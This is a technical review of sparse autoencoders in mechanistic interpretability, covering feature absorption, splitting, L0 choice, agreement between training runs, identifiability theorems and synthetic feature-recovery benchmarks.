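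Since the true L0 of a real network is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Atoms that contain parts of the same features are more similar to each other, and in the toy model the average was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

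The evidence rules out low L0 values more clearly than it identifies the right one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. There may also be no single correct value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to represent one feature more cleanly than at lower values, while others had become mixtures.

If roughly 200 atoms are active, the coherence guarantee for known dictionaries is of little use here. It covers at most 25 active atoms for a dictionary of 32,768 atoms in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

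### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

Dorrell's condition for local minima of the L1 loss explains why some combinations of features do not survive training. For two latents, the condition works as follows:

1. Take the second latent's activations, divide them by their mean and subtract 1. The result is −1 whenever the latent is off.
2. Keep only the inputs on which the first latent is off, and find the lowest and highest of these values.
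3. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two atoms must lie between them.

The same must be true with the two latents exchanged. With more latents, the negative cosines form a list, which must be a weighted average of the corresponding lists of values.

The separate dictionary for dogs and labradors fails this test. Its atoms are orthogonal, so the required number is 0. When the labrador latent is off, the dog latent's values are −1 and 2.33, and 0 lies between them. But when the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is always off too, so the labrador latent's only value is −1. The condition would hold only if both atoms pointed in the same direction.

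The gradual change described earlier explains this failure. Moving part of the dog direction into the labrador atom lets the dog latent fire less on labradors. If some labradors were not dogs, the dog latent would need negative activations on them to cancel the added dog direction, which the autoencoder does not allow. Inputs that activate one latent without the other therefore protect that latent's atom from such changes.

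The merged dictionary's atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The labrador latent takes the values −1 and 9 when the dog latent is off, and the dog latent takes the values −1 and 4 when the labrador latent is off. The dictionary passes because the required number, −0.71, lies within both ranges. The two latents now represent mutually exclusive categories, "labrador" and "other dog". Such categories always pass if their atoms are orthogonal and some inputs belong to none of them. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the new categories is "everything that has no latent of its own".

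He tested the condition on an L1 autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small's layer 8 activations for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. No pair among the 3,700 sufficiently active latents (about 14 million pairs) violated it, and neither did samples of up to 100 latents. We would expect this result if training had removed any hierarchies. The merged dictionary would pass too, so passing does not show that the latents are the network's features.

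The same autoencoder had no violations on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. It also had more violations on layers further from layer 8. Many of the violations were hierarchies that the training data did not contain. For example, one latent that responded to French loan words in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. A violation of this kind indicates that the dictionary is no longer optimal for the data, so the condition provides a warning sign that is easy to check when no labels are available.

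### What can stay in the residual

Dorrell derived a similar condition for features that the dictionary leaves out. A missing feature can remain in the residual if it varies widely enough while each latent is off. A missing "labrador" feature cannot meet this condition if the dictionary has a "dog" latent, because "labrador" is always off when "dog" is. The dog atom must then include part of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal. This agrees with the hedging calculation above.

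Partial dependence can cause the same problem. Suppose yellow appears weakly at night and at full strength only in daytime. If yellow is missing from the dictionary, a "daytime" latent is unstable when the daytime and yellow directions are sufficiently opposed, but not when they are aligned. A stronger sparsity penalty (larger λ) makes the condition easier to satisfy, so the autoencoder can leave out more features.

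### Splitting without limit

With enough latents, features keep splitting until almost every input needs at most one latent. An atom that points in the same direction as an input can replace two others and lower the L1 penalty, as in the tiling of a circle. Dorrell shows that when the dictionary is wide enough, an optimal solution gives each input its own atom.

A dictionary often needs fewer atoms than there are inputs, because inputs on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share an atom and inputs within λ/2 of the offset need none. Once every residual is shorter than λ/2, adding another latent doesn't reduce the loss.

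A single feature can also need two latents. If the data vary along one line and λ is small, the best offset is the median. If the feature is off in more than half the inputs, the median is at zero, and one latent covers all the active cases. If it is active in more than half, data lie on both sides of the median, so the optimal autoencoder uses two latents with opposite atoms. This fits earlier observations of pairs of frequently active latents with opposite atoms in Gemma 2 autoencoders.

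These results describe ideal dictionaries of unlimited width. In practice, general latents may survive or return as dictionaries grow, and most of the features in Peng and colleagues' smallest dictionaries persisted.

### Features that cancel out

Cui and colleagues studied a simpler autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty or offsets and uses its atoms as encoder directions. In their examples, the atoms are correct but the codes are not. In the first, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The latents' activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing from the code. In the second example, three features point 120 degrees apart and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the activations are 0.3, 0 and 0.

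Part of this loss would occur with any autoencoder, because equal amounts of three directions 120 degrees apart add up to zero. The 0.3 that all three features share therefore cancels out of the activation vector. Subtracting it from each feature leaves the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the vector exactly. A search could find this code, but the one-pass encoder does not.

In the second example, a ReLU autoencoder with four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of the two axes, would reconstruct every vector perfectly, while the true directions leave an error. Cui and colleagues' claim that the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss whenever there are at least as many latents as features and the superposed features form opposite pairs or polygons therefore cannot hold for every width. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct may learn neither the true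 atoms nor the right codes.

They also prove that the true directions are optimal when features are so sparse that almost every active input contains only one, and no two directions have a positive overlap. If the numbers of latents and features are also equal, the true directions are the only optimal solution.

One proposal for less sparse features weights each dimension of the activation vector separately in the reconstruction error, with smaller weights for dimensions that mix more features. This reportedly made latents more interpretable. But the method depends on the choice of coordinates, and the residual stream has no natural axes.

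### Training that stops too early

The failures described so far occur even when training reaches the lowest possible loss, but training can also get stuck at a higher loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) analyse the reconstruction loss for independent features that almost never occur together in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

In their example, two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the autoencoder has two latents and k = 1. The first latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and the unscaled atom (0.5, 0.5), and the second never fires. The autoencoder reconstructs either feature as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Changing the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss, and neither can a small change to the encoder alone. The second latent receives no gradient because it never fires, so it cannot learn either feature.

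Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. Suppose an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent gets two or more features. For every such division, there is a point of this kind with a loss above zero.

An autoencoder can also reach zero loss without recovering the true features. It only has to reconstruct each feature when that feature occurs alone, and dictionaries with none of the true directions can do this. However, this analysis leaves out the L1 penalty, which can favour the true dictionary.

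They also explain absorption as training getting stuck in a poor solution, with one latent for border collies and another for the remaining dog breeds. In their theorem, "dog" is only a group of breeds and has no direction of its own. Better optimisation should reduce absorption if this is the main cause, but not if absorption lowers the loss, as Dorrell and Chanin and colleagues argue. The first-letter results fit the second explanation better, since absorption was more common in sparser autoencoders.

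Tang and colleagues tested two remedies. Resetting dead latents lowered the final loss of an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. Feature anchoring adds a penalty that keeps some latents close to known directions. On synthetic data with 1,000 features, it raised the share of them that a TopK autoencoder recovered, from 84.9% to 87.6%. Anchoring requires knowing some of the features in advance.

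### Which failures more data or compute could cure

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* analyses the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, as if the training set were unlimited. Merging and splitting lower even this loss, so they do not result from having too few examples. Absorption and differences between training runs arise because latents are learned in sequence, and the first ones change what is left for later ones to explain.

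| Failure | More data of the same kind | Better optimisation | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | no | no | a smaller dictionary |
| Absorption | no | no | a different loss, such as Matryoshka |
| Hedging | no | no | more latents |
| Mixtures from a low L0 | no | no | a higher L0 from the start of training |
| Features that cancel out | no | no | other layers or inputs where they do not cancel |
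| Errors of a one-pass encoder | no | only partly | a search for each code |
| Getting stuck | no | yes | resetting dead latents, several training runs |

More compute can help with several of these problems because it allows wider dictionaries, tests of different L0 values, searches for codes and repeated training runs. But a wider dictionary makes absorption worse, and more compute doesn't change which dictionary has the lowest loss.

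Different data can help if a hierarchy holds only in the training set. If a programming term appears only in Python code, adding code in other languages provides inputs that activate the term's latent without the "Python" feature, as Dorrell's condition requires. No such inputs exist for labradors and dogs, or for "short" and the letter S, because the first always implies the second.

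## Whether independently trained dictionaries agree

Absorption lowers the loss, so it should appear in every training run, but where training gets stuck can depend on the random weights it starts from. Researchers can measure this dependence without knowing the true features by training several autoencoders and comparing their atoms and codes. Their estimates of agreement vary widely, partly because they count matches differently.

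### Matching rules and thresholds

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their latents. The simplest rule is to pair each atom with the most similar atom in the other dictionary, which allows several atoms to share a partner. The mean correlation coefficient uses a one-to-one matching instead.

Suppose one run learns atoms at 0 and 30 degrees, and another learns atoms at 10 and 90 degrees. Both atoms from the first run are closest to the atom at 10 degrees, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.94, so matching each atom to its closest counterpart gives an average of 0.96. One-to-one matching pairs the atom at 30 degrees with the one at 90, which lowers the average to 0.74. The choice of rule matters less for trained dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules matched almost the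 same atoms (98% overlap).

Many studies report the share of atoms whose match exceeds a cosine of 0.7. This threshold allows angles of up to 46 degrees, which is lenient for showing that two atoms represent the same thing. It is still far above chance in high dimensions. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random atoms has an absolute cosine of about 0.14.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean best cosine, the share of latents whose best match exceeds 0.7, and a stricter share. The stricter share counts a latent only if matching by encoder direction and matching by atom give the same partner, both with cosines above 0.7. The paper excludes collapsed latents, which would otherwise affect the shares.

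The mean cosine similarity between paired atoms is easy to confuse with the share of atoms that match. If 75% of pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have 0.35, the mean is 0.80, even though a quarter of the atoms have no real counterpart in the other dictionary.

### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the starting weights. Under the strict rule, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

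With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the model's features.

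Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.80 between runs. They chose the settings with the highest agreement for each design, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve rather than a typical value. Agreement also depended on how often a latent was active, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. A language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions at an average of 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with cosines below 0.11.

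These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Song and colleagues report the mean cosine similarity between atoms, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents that match, which also depends on the encoder. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries get wider. However, Paulo and Belrose trained their autoencoders on 16 times as many tokens, which should have increased agreement.

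Studies differ on which autoencoder design gives the most consistent dictionaries. TopK and BatchTopK did best in Song and colleagues' comparison. Many of the L1 autoencoder's latents were rarely active there, which lowered its average. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, with about 60 active latents, 81% of the L1 autoencoder's atoms reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK. But the L1 autoencoder explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK, so it may have gained some of the extra agreement by giving up accuracy.

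Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each atom reappeared in the other runs. Atoms reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, but about half reappeared in at least 95% and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable atoms were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing unstable atoms damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

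The unstable atoms from different runs spanned similar subspaces, so they were not random. A simulation in 32 dimensions suggests how this can happen. Of 100 features, 80 had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs found nearly the same atoms for the 80, but an atom for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs recovered the same plane but represented it with different atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

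| Study | Activations | Latents | Agreement between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% of latents, strict rule |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | 30% of latents, strict rule |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | mean cosine 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 75% of atoms above 0.7 |

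### Dictionaries of different sizes

Two dictionaries of the same size could agree perfectly and still differ from a larger one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 atoms. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

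Latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 of the next smaller one, including a latent that responded to the phrase "make sure". Latents with a close match tended to increase the error, because the autoencoder then counted the same content twice. Replacing the old latents with their new counterparts solved this problem. For autoencoders on Gemma 2, Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 after exploratory tests, so the cutoff for a close match depends on the model.

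Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones. To study these, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary. It broke the atom of an "Einstein" latent into directions for science, famous people, Germany and a few other things. Given such a list, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

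"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features. The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their features are divisible. A second autoencoder, trained to break the first one's atoms into smaller parts, explained only 55% of the variance in those atoms. Even if an atom for Einstein can be partly rebuilt from directions for scientists and Germany, the network could still have a separate Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with theirs.

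### More data and longer training

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction with 5 million vectors was close to the reference, but few latents met the strict rule.

| Training vectors | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
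| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even at 5 million, matching by encoder direction and matching by atom gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. Most latents therefore had a recognisable counterpart long before their directions matched closely.

The effect may not come from data alone. The paper states that the number of training steps was fixed and that each activation vector was used once, but this is hard to reconcile with its constant batch size of 2,048. At that size, 5 million vectors last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. The runs may also have shared starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent.

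Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a similar delay over training time. On a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, so a low, stable loss is poor evidence that the atoms have settled. The similarity approached 0.73, 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries.

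Longer training does not remove all disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable atoms fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge, but their proof assumes that all optimal dictionaries are identical except for the order of their atoms, and more data cannot make that assumption true.

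### Why stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes

Reading activations as a list of what a text contains requires the codes to agree as well as the atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary does not ensure this. Their counterexample has four atoms in one plane, for instance (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (3, 3) is 3 times each of the first two atoms, but also 2.24 times each of the last two. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct the vector perfectly with no active atom in common. Using the last two atoms gives a lower L1 penalty, but TopK allows either pair. The theorem does not show that training produces such dictionaries.

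The restricted isometry property would exclude these cases. Nelson and colleagues' approximate version covers only sets of atoms that occur in the data. If S is the set of atoms active in either of two random inputs, ‖Dz‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z that uses only atoms in S.

To estimate how far a dictionary is from this ideal, they form the matrix of inner products between the atoms in S and average (λᵢ − 1)² over its eigenvalues λᵢ. The result, R, is zero if the atoms are at right angles. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.2 and 1.8, so R is 0.64. Because R is an average, it can be small even when a few combinations of atoms are far from the ideal, whereas δ depends on the worst combination.

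Their theorem also makes two assumptions about the codes:

- Sufficient richness: for any two atoms i and j, two random inputs have some chance of sharing atom i and no other. There is also some chance that one input contains i, the other contains j, and they share no atoms.
- Sufficient diversity: for every support that occurs, the coefficients fill some region of k-dimensional space, with a probability density that stays above a positive constant there.

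Hierarchies violate the richness assumption, because two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog". The diversity assumption is stronger than in the original paper, which required only one varied batch of codes for each support. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, Nelson and colleagues found that this requirement was too weak, because the varied codes have to come from inputs that also share a support in the second autoencoder.

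Under these conditions, two autoencoders that reconstruct almost every input well have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. The difference between them goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. For autoencoders trained on real activations, the reconstruction error is far from zero.

### The identifiable autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues then made three changes to a TopK autoencoder to bring it closer to the theorem's conditions:

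1. Signed codes: the encoder keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. One atom can then represent both directions along a line.
2. An isometry penalty: the loss includes 0.1 × R. To estimate R cheaply, they use the 2k latents with the largest pre-activations for one input, since these are likely to overlap.
3. A multistep encoder: starting from z = 0, the encoder computes a new code from Mz + W(x − b) five times, keeping the k largest entries each time. The learned matrix M lets active latents suppress others that overlap with them.

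The identifiable autoencoder (iSAE) uses the first two changes, and iSAE-ME uses all three. In the table, support overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. All autoencoders had 4,096 latents and k = 40.

| Data and design | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine of atoms | Support overlap, encoder | Support overlap, matching pursuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
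| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, signed codes | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M, signed codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

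On synthetic data, the full model was almost perfectly consistent. Some of the gain from signed codes came from how the data was generated, which used 4,096 random atoms with positive and negative coefficients. An ordinary TopK autoencoder would need 8,192 latents to represent both directions of every atom.

The order was different on Pythia-160M. Signed codes alone gave the most consistent supports, with an overlap of 0.631, or about 31 shared atoms out of 40 active ones. The full model had the lowest reconstruction error, but its overlap was only 0.375, or about 22 shared atoms, slightly below plain TopK. Results on the vision model DINOv2 were similar, except that iSAE was the most consistent.

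As intended, the isometry penalty lowered R on Pythia-160M from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. It also made the supports chosen by matching pursuit more consistent, but not those chosen by the encoder.

Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining inconsistency to optimisation and add that their dictionaries may be too small. Alternatively, the activations may not have unique sparse codes. A more flexible encoder would then find more ways to reconstruct the same vector, which would explain why the error fell while the codes diverged. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

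### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues assume instead that true atoms exist, and ask what dictionaries of different sizes should then have in common. They suppose that every input is exactly a non-negative linear combination of at most K of M atoms. The atoms must be well separated, meaning that their matrix A satisfies ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Any competing dictionary must also be well separated at its own sparsity level.

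Classical uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries with the same M and K. Peng and colleagues' first theorem lets both vary. If every set of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, then:

- No other exact dictionary has M atoms and a maximum of K active, apart from reorderings.
- No exact dictionary of any size has a maximum below K.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

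The proof links each true atom to the competing atoms that reconstruct it. If the competing dictionary never uses 2K atoms, every group of true atoms is linked to at least as many competing ones, so the competing dictionary cannot be smaller than the true one. The theorem does not settle the case of more than M atoms and a maximum of K or more.

Real dictionaries are probably too small and never exact, so the second theorem, the recovery principle, is more relevant. It covers dictionaries with m < M atoms, the correct K and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. The inputs must each contain exactly K atoms, with strengths spread over a continuous range. No atom may always occur with another. Let pᵢ be the frequency of atom i, and let T(m) be the total frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers atom i,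 in both direction and activation, if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

Suppose the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i². The total frequency of all atoms beyond the m-th is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem guarantees recovery of roughly the √(m/C) most common atoms. Even with C = 1, that is only 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 in a dictionary of 131,072. For a general exponent α > 1, the number grows as m^(1−1/α). In Peng and colleagues' simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of atoms than the theorem guarantees.

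### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, raising k from 32 for the smaller sizes to 128 for the two largest. Text-embedding models produce one vector per text, so the results may not carry over to the token-by-token activations that most autoencoder research examines.

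Of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron persisted in every larger dictionary, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. For 60% and 66% of the latents, activations also matched in every larger dictionary, with a correlation of at least 0.7. Tiling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the persistence, since it would make activations match much less often than directions. However, the 4,096-atom dictionaries were hardly overcomplete, because the two models have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions.

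One test of agreement across data used autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on five different collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so similarity between the collections alone does not explain the agreement.

The theory also predicts that a large enough dictionary recovers general features and their special cases together. Peng and colleagues tested this with hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. For each known category, they chose the latent and threshold with the best F1 score on training examples, then tested that pair on new examples. At every level of the hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

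Some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows how often the Gemini latent for the prefix "a" was active on texts with three longer prefixes.

| Latents | ab | ap | as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues compare such atoms to molecules that break up into their components as the dictionary grows. When they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip disappeared, which suggests that a low k caused it.

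### Parents and children

This result seems to contradict Dorrell's, in which a dictionary with separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador" is unstable. One difference is that Dorrell studied an L1 penalty, which favours the merged dictionary, while Peng and colleagues minimise reconstruction error with a limit on the number of active atoms. A limit of one also favours merging, but with a limit of two, the separate and merged dictionaries both reconstruct the example perfectly, so the objective doesn't favour merging.

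Varying feature strengths break the tie in favour of separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador". Let d and l be the dog and labrador directions, and suppose a labrador produces the activation vector 2d + 5l. Representing it with the atoms d and d + l would take coefficients of −3 and 5, and a non-negative autoencoder cannot produce the −3. The gradual shift that Chanin and colleagues analysed has the same problem if a child feature can be stronger than its parent, as Peng and colleagues assume. With an L1 penalty, varying strengths no longer guarantee that the separate atoms are favoured, because Dorrell's condition fails if "labrador" never occurs without "dog", whatever their strengths.

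The size of the penalty also matters. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a penalty of λ for each active latent when k related child features are active together. Coding each child separately adds kλ to the loss. Using a single latent for their common direction adds λ, plus an error of α² for each child, where α is the size of the part of each child that the common direction leaves out. The single latent gives a lower loss if λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With two children and α = 0.5, this threshold is λ = 0.5.

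The results also apply to different dictionary sizes. Dorrell's unlimited splitting needs a dictionary wide enough to give each input its own atom, while the recovery principle assumes fewer atoms than the network has features. A parent could return as the number of atoms approaches the number of features, then split again once the dictionary grows beyond that.

Finally, Peng and colleagues use a more lenient criterion for recovery. In the merged dictionary, the labrador latent has an F1 score of 1, and the dog latent scores 0.8 even though it misses a third of all dogs. Their theorem for hierarchies also guarantees only the activations. One can subtract part of the parent's direction from the child's atom and raise the parent's activation to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. The child atom can therefore point in the wrong direction even when both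 parent and child have high F1 scores.

### Could agreement come from a shared bias?

Runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the network's features, such as a shared starting point or the training procedure. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Earlier work used this collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and might have found less agreement with independent runs. In Liu's experiments, resetting dead latents briefly raised the similarity between runs to 0.89, but it then fell below the level without resets.

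A preference built into the method is harder to detect by comparing runs. With an L1 penalty, for example, every successful run will merge the dog and labrador features into the same wrong atom, so the runs will agree. Low agreement can also be misleading. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, autoencoders had 160 latents for 80 true features. The mean correlation with the true features was 0.95, but between runs it was 0.77, because the runs used the spare latents differently.

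Gerasimov and colleagues ran a control on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable atoms fell sharply, although many latents still scored well on automated interpretability. High agreement therefore depends on something the network has learned, not on the autoencoder alone. But the method could still distort what the network learned in the same way in every run.

Peng and colleagues' tests on known categories are better evidence that bias alone does not explain the agreement, because the labels for places and species did not come from an autoencoder. Their comparisons across sizes and datasets are less informative because all the dictionaries used the same TopK design. The same limitation applies to the roughly 11,000 latents with matching activations that they found in the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries.

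A stronger test would match atoms between dictionaries trained by methods with different biases, such as an L1 penalty and TopK with a large k. An atom found with both methods is harder to attribute to the bias of either one. But both methods are based on the assumption that codes are sparse and linear, so agreement between them could not show that this assumption is correct.

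## Recovery tests where the true features are known

Testing whether a dictionary is correct requires data with known features, because dictionaries can agree with each other and all be wrong. Researchers have to generate this data themselves. They choose a dictionary, draw sparse codes at random and add up the active atoms to make each vector. They then train an autoencoder on these vectors and compare its atoms and activations with the true ones. In a typical setup, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses 3,072 random atoms in 768 dimensions and activates each one independently with the same probability, for an average of 60 active atoms per vector.

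These tests can show that a method fails even when the sparse linear model is exactly right, but not that the model is right for a real network. How well the results apply to a real network also depends on how many features it has, how often they are active and how they depend on each other, all of which are unknown.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made the synthetic data less tidy than usual. Their model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time:

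- Frequency: the most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs, the rarest on about 0.05%.
- Hierarchy: 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children is active at once.
- Correlation: there are weak random correlations between features on top of the hierarchy.
- Crowding: a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

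Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because dictionaries for language models are probably also smaller than the number of features. They trained five designs with L0 values from 15 to 45, each autoencoder on 200 million vectors. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered atoms and activations best but had poor reconstructions. Matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but poor recovery. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly, falling between the other two on both measures. This pattern held when the correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy changed. When feature strengths varied widely, however, the plain L1 autoencoder had the most accurate atoms.

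The best autoencoder, a Matryoshka, had an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, trained with labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974, so the vectors contain nearly all the information needed to tell which of these features are active. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each had its own threshold, tuned to maximise its F1 score, while a latent counted as active whenever its activation was above zero. Raising L0 led to fewer misses but more false activations, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B.

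To investigate matching pursuit, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, which makes the features overlap more. Explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit, where it rose even though MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit's search reduces reconstruction error by using accidental overlaps between features.

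### Good reconstructions from random atoms

A search can explain part of the variance even with atoms unrelated to the data, as a rough calculation shows. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best match for a vector has an absolute cosine of about 0.14, so subtracting its contribution removes 0.14², or about 2%, of the squared length. If each of 25 steps removes the same share of what remains, the reconstruction explains about 40% of the variance. The same estimate gives about 20% in 1,536 dimensions and 75% in 256. These figures are somewhat too high, because the search uses the best atoms first and later steps remove less, but they show why a search reconstructs better when there are more atoms per dimension.

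A one-pass encoder gains less from such overlaps, because it counts the part that similar atoms share more than once.

### The right settings and the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used simpler data with many more features per dimension. They drew 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 were active at a time. All autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

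When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. By the estimate above, a search with 20 random atoms could explain around 90% of the variance in this space, so explaining 67% is not evidence that the learned atoms match the true features.

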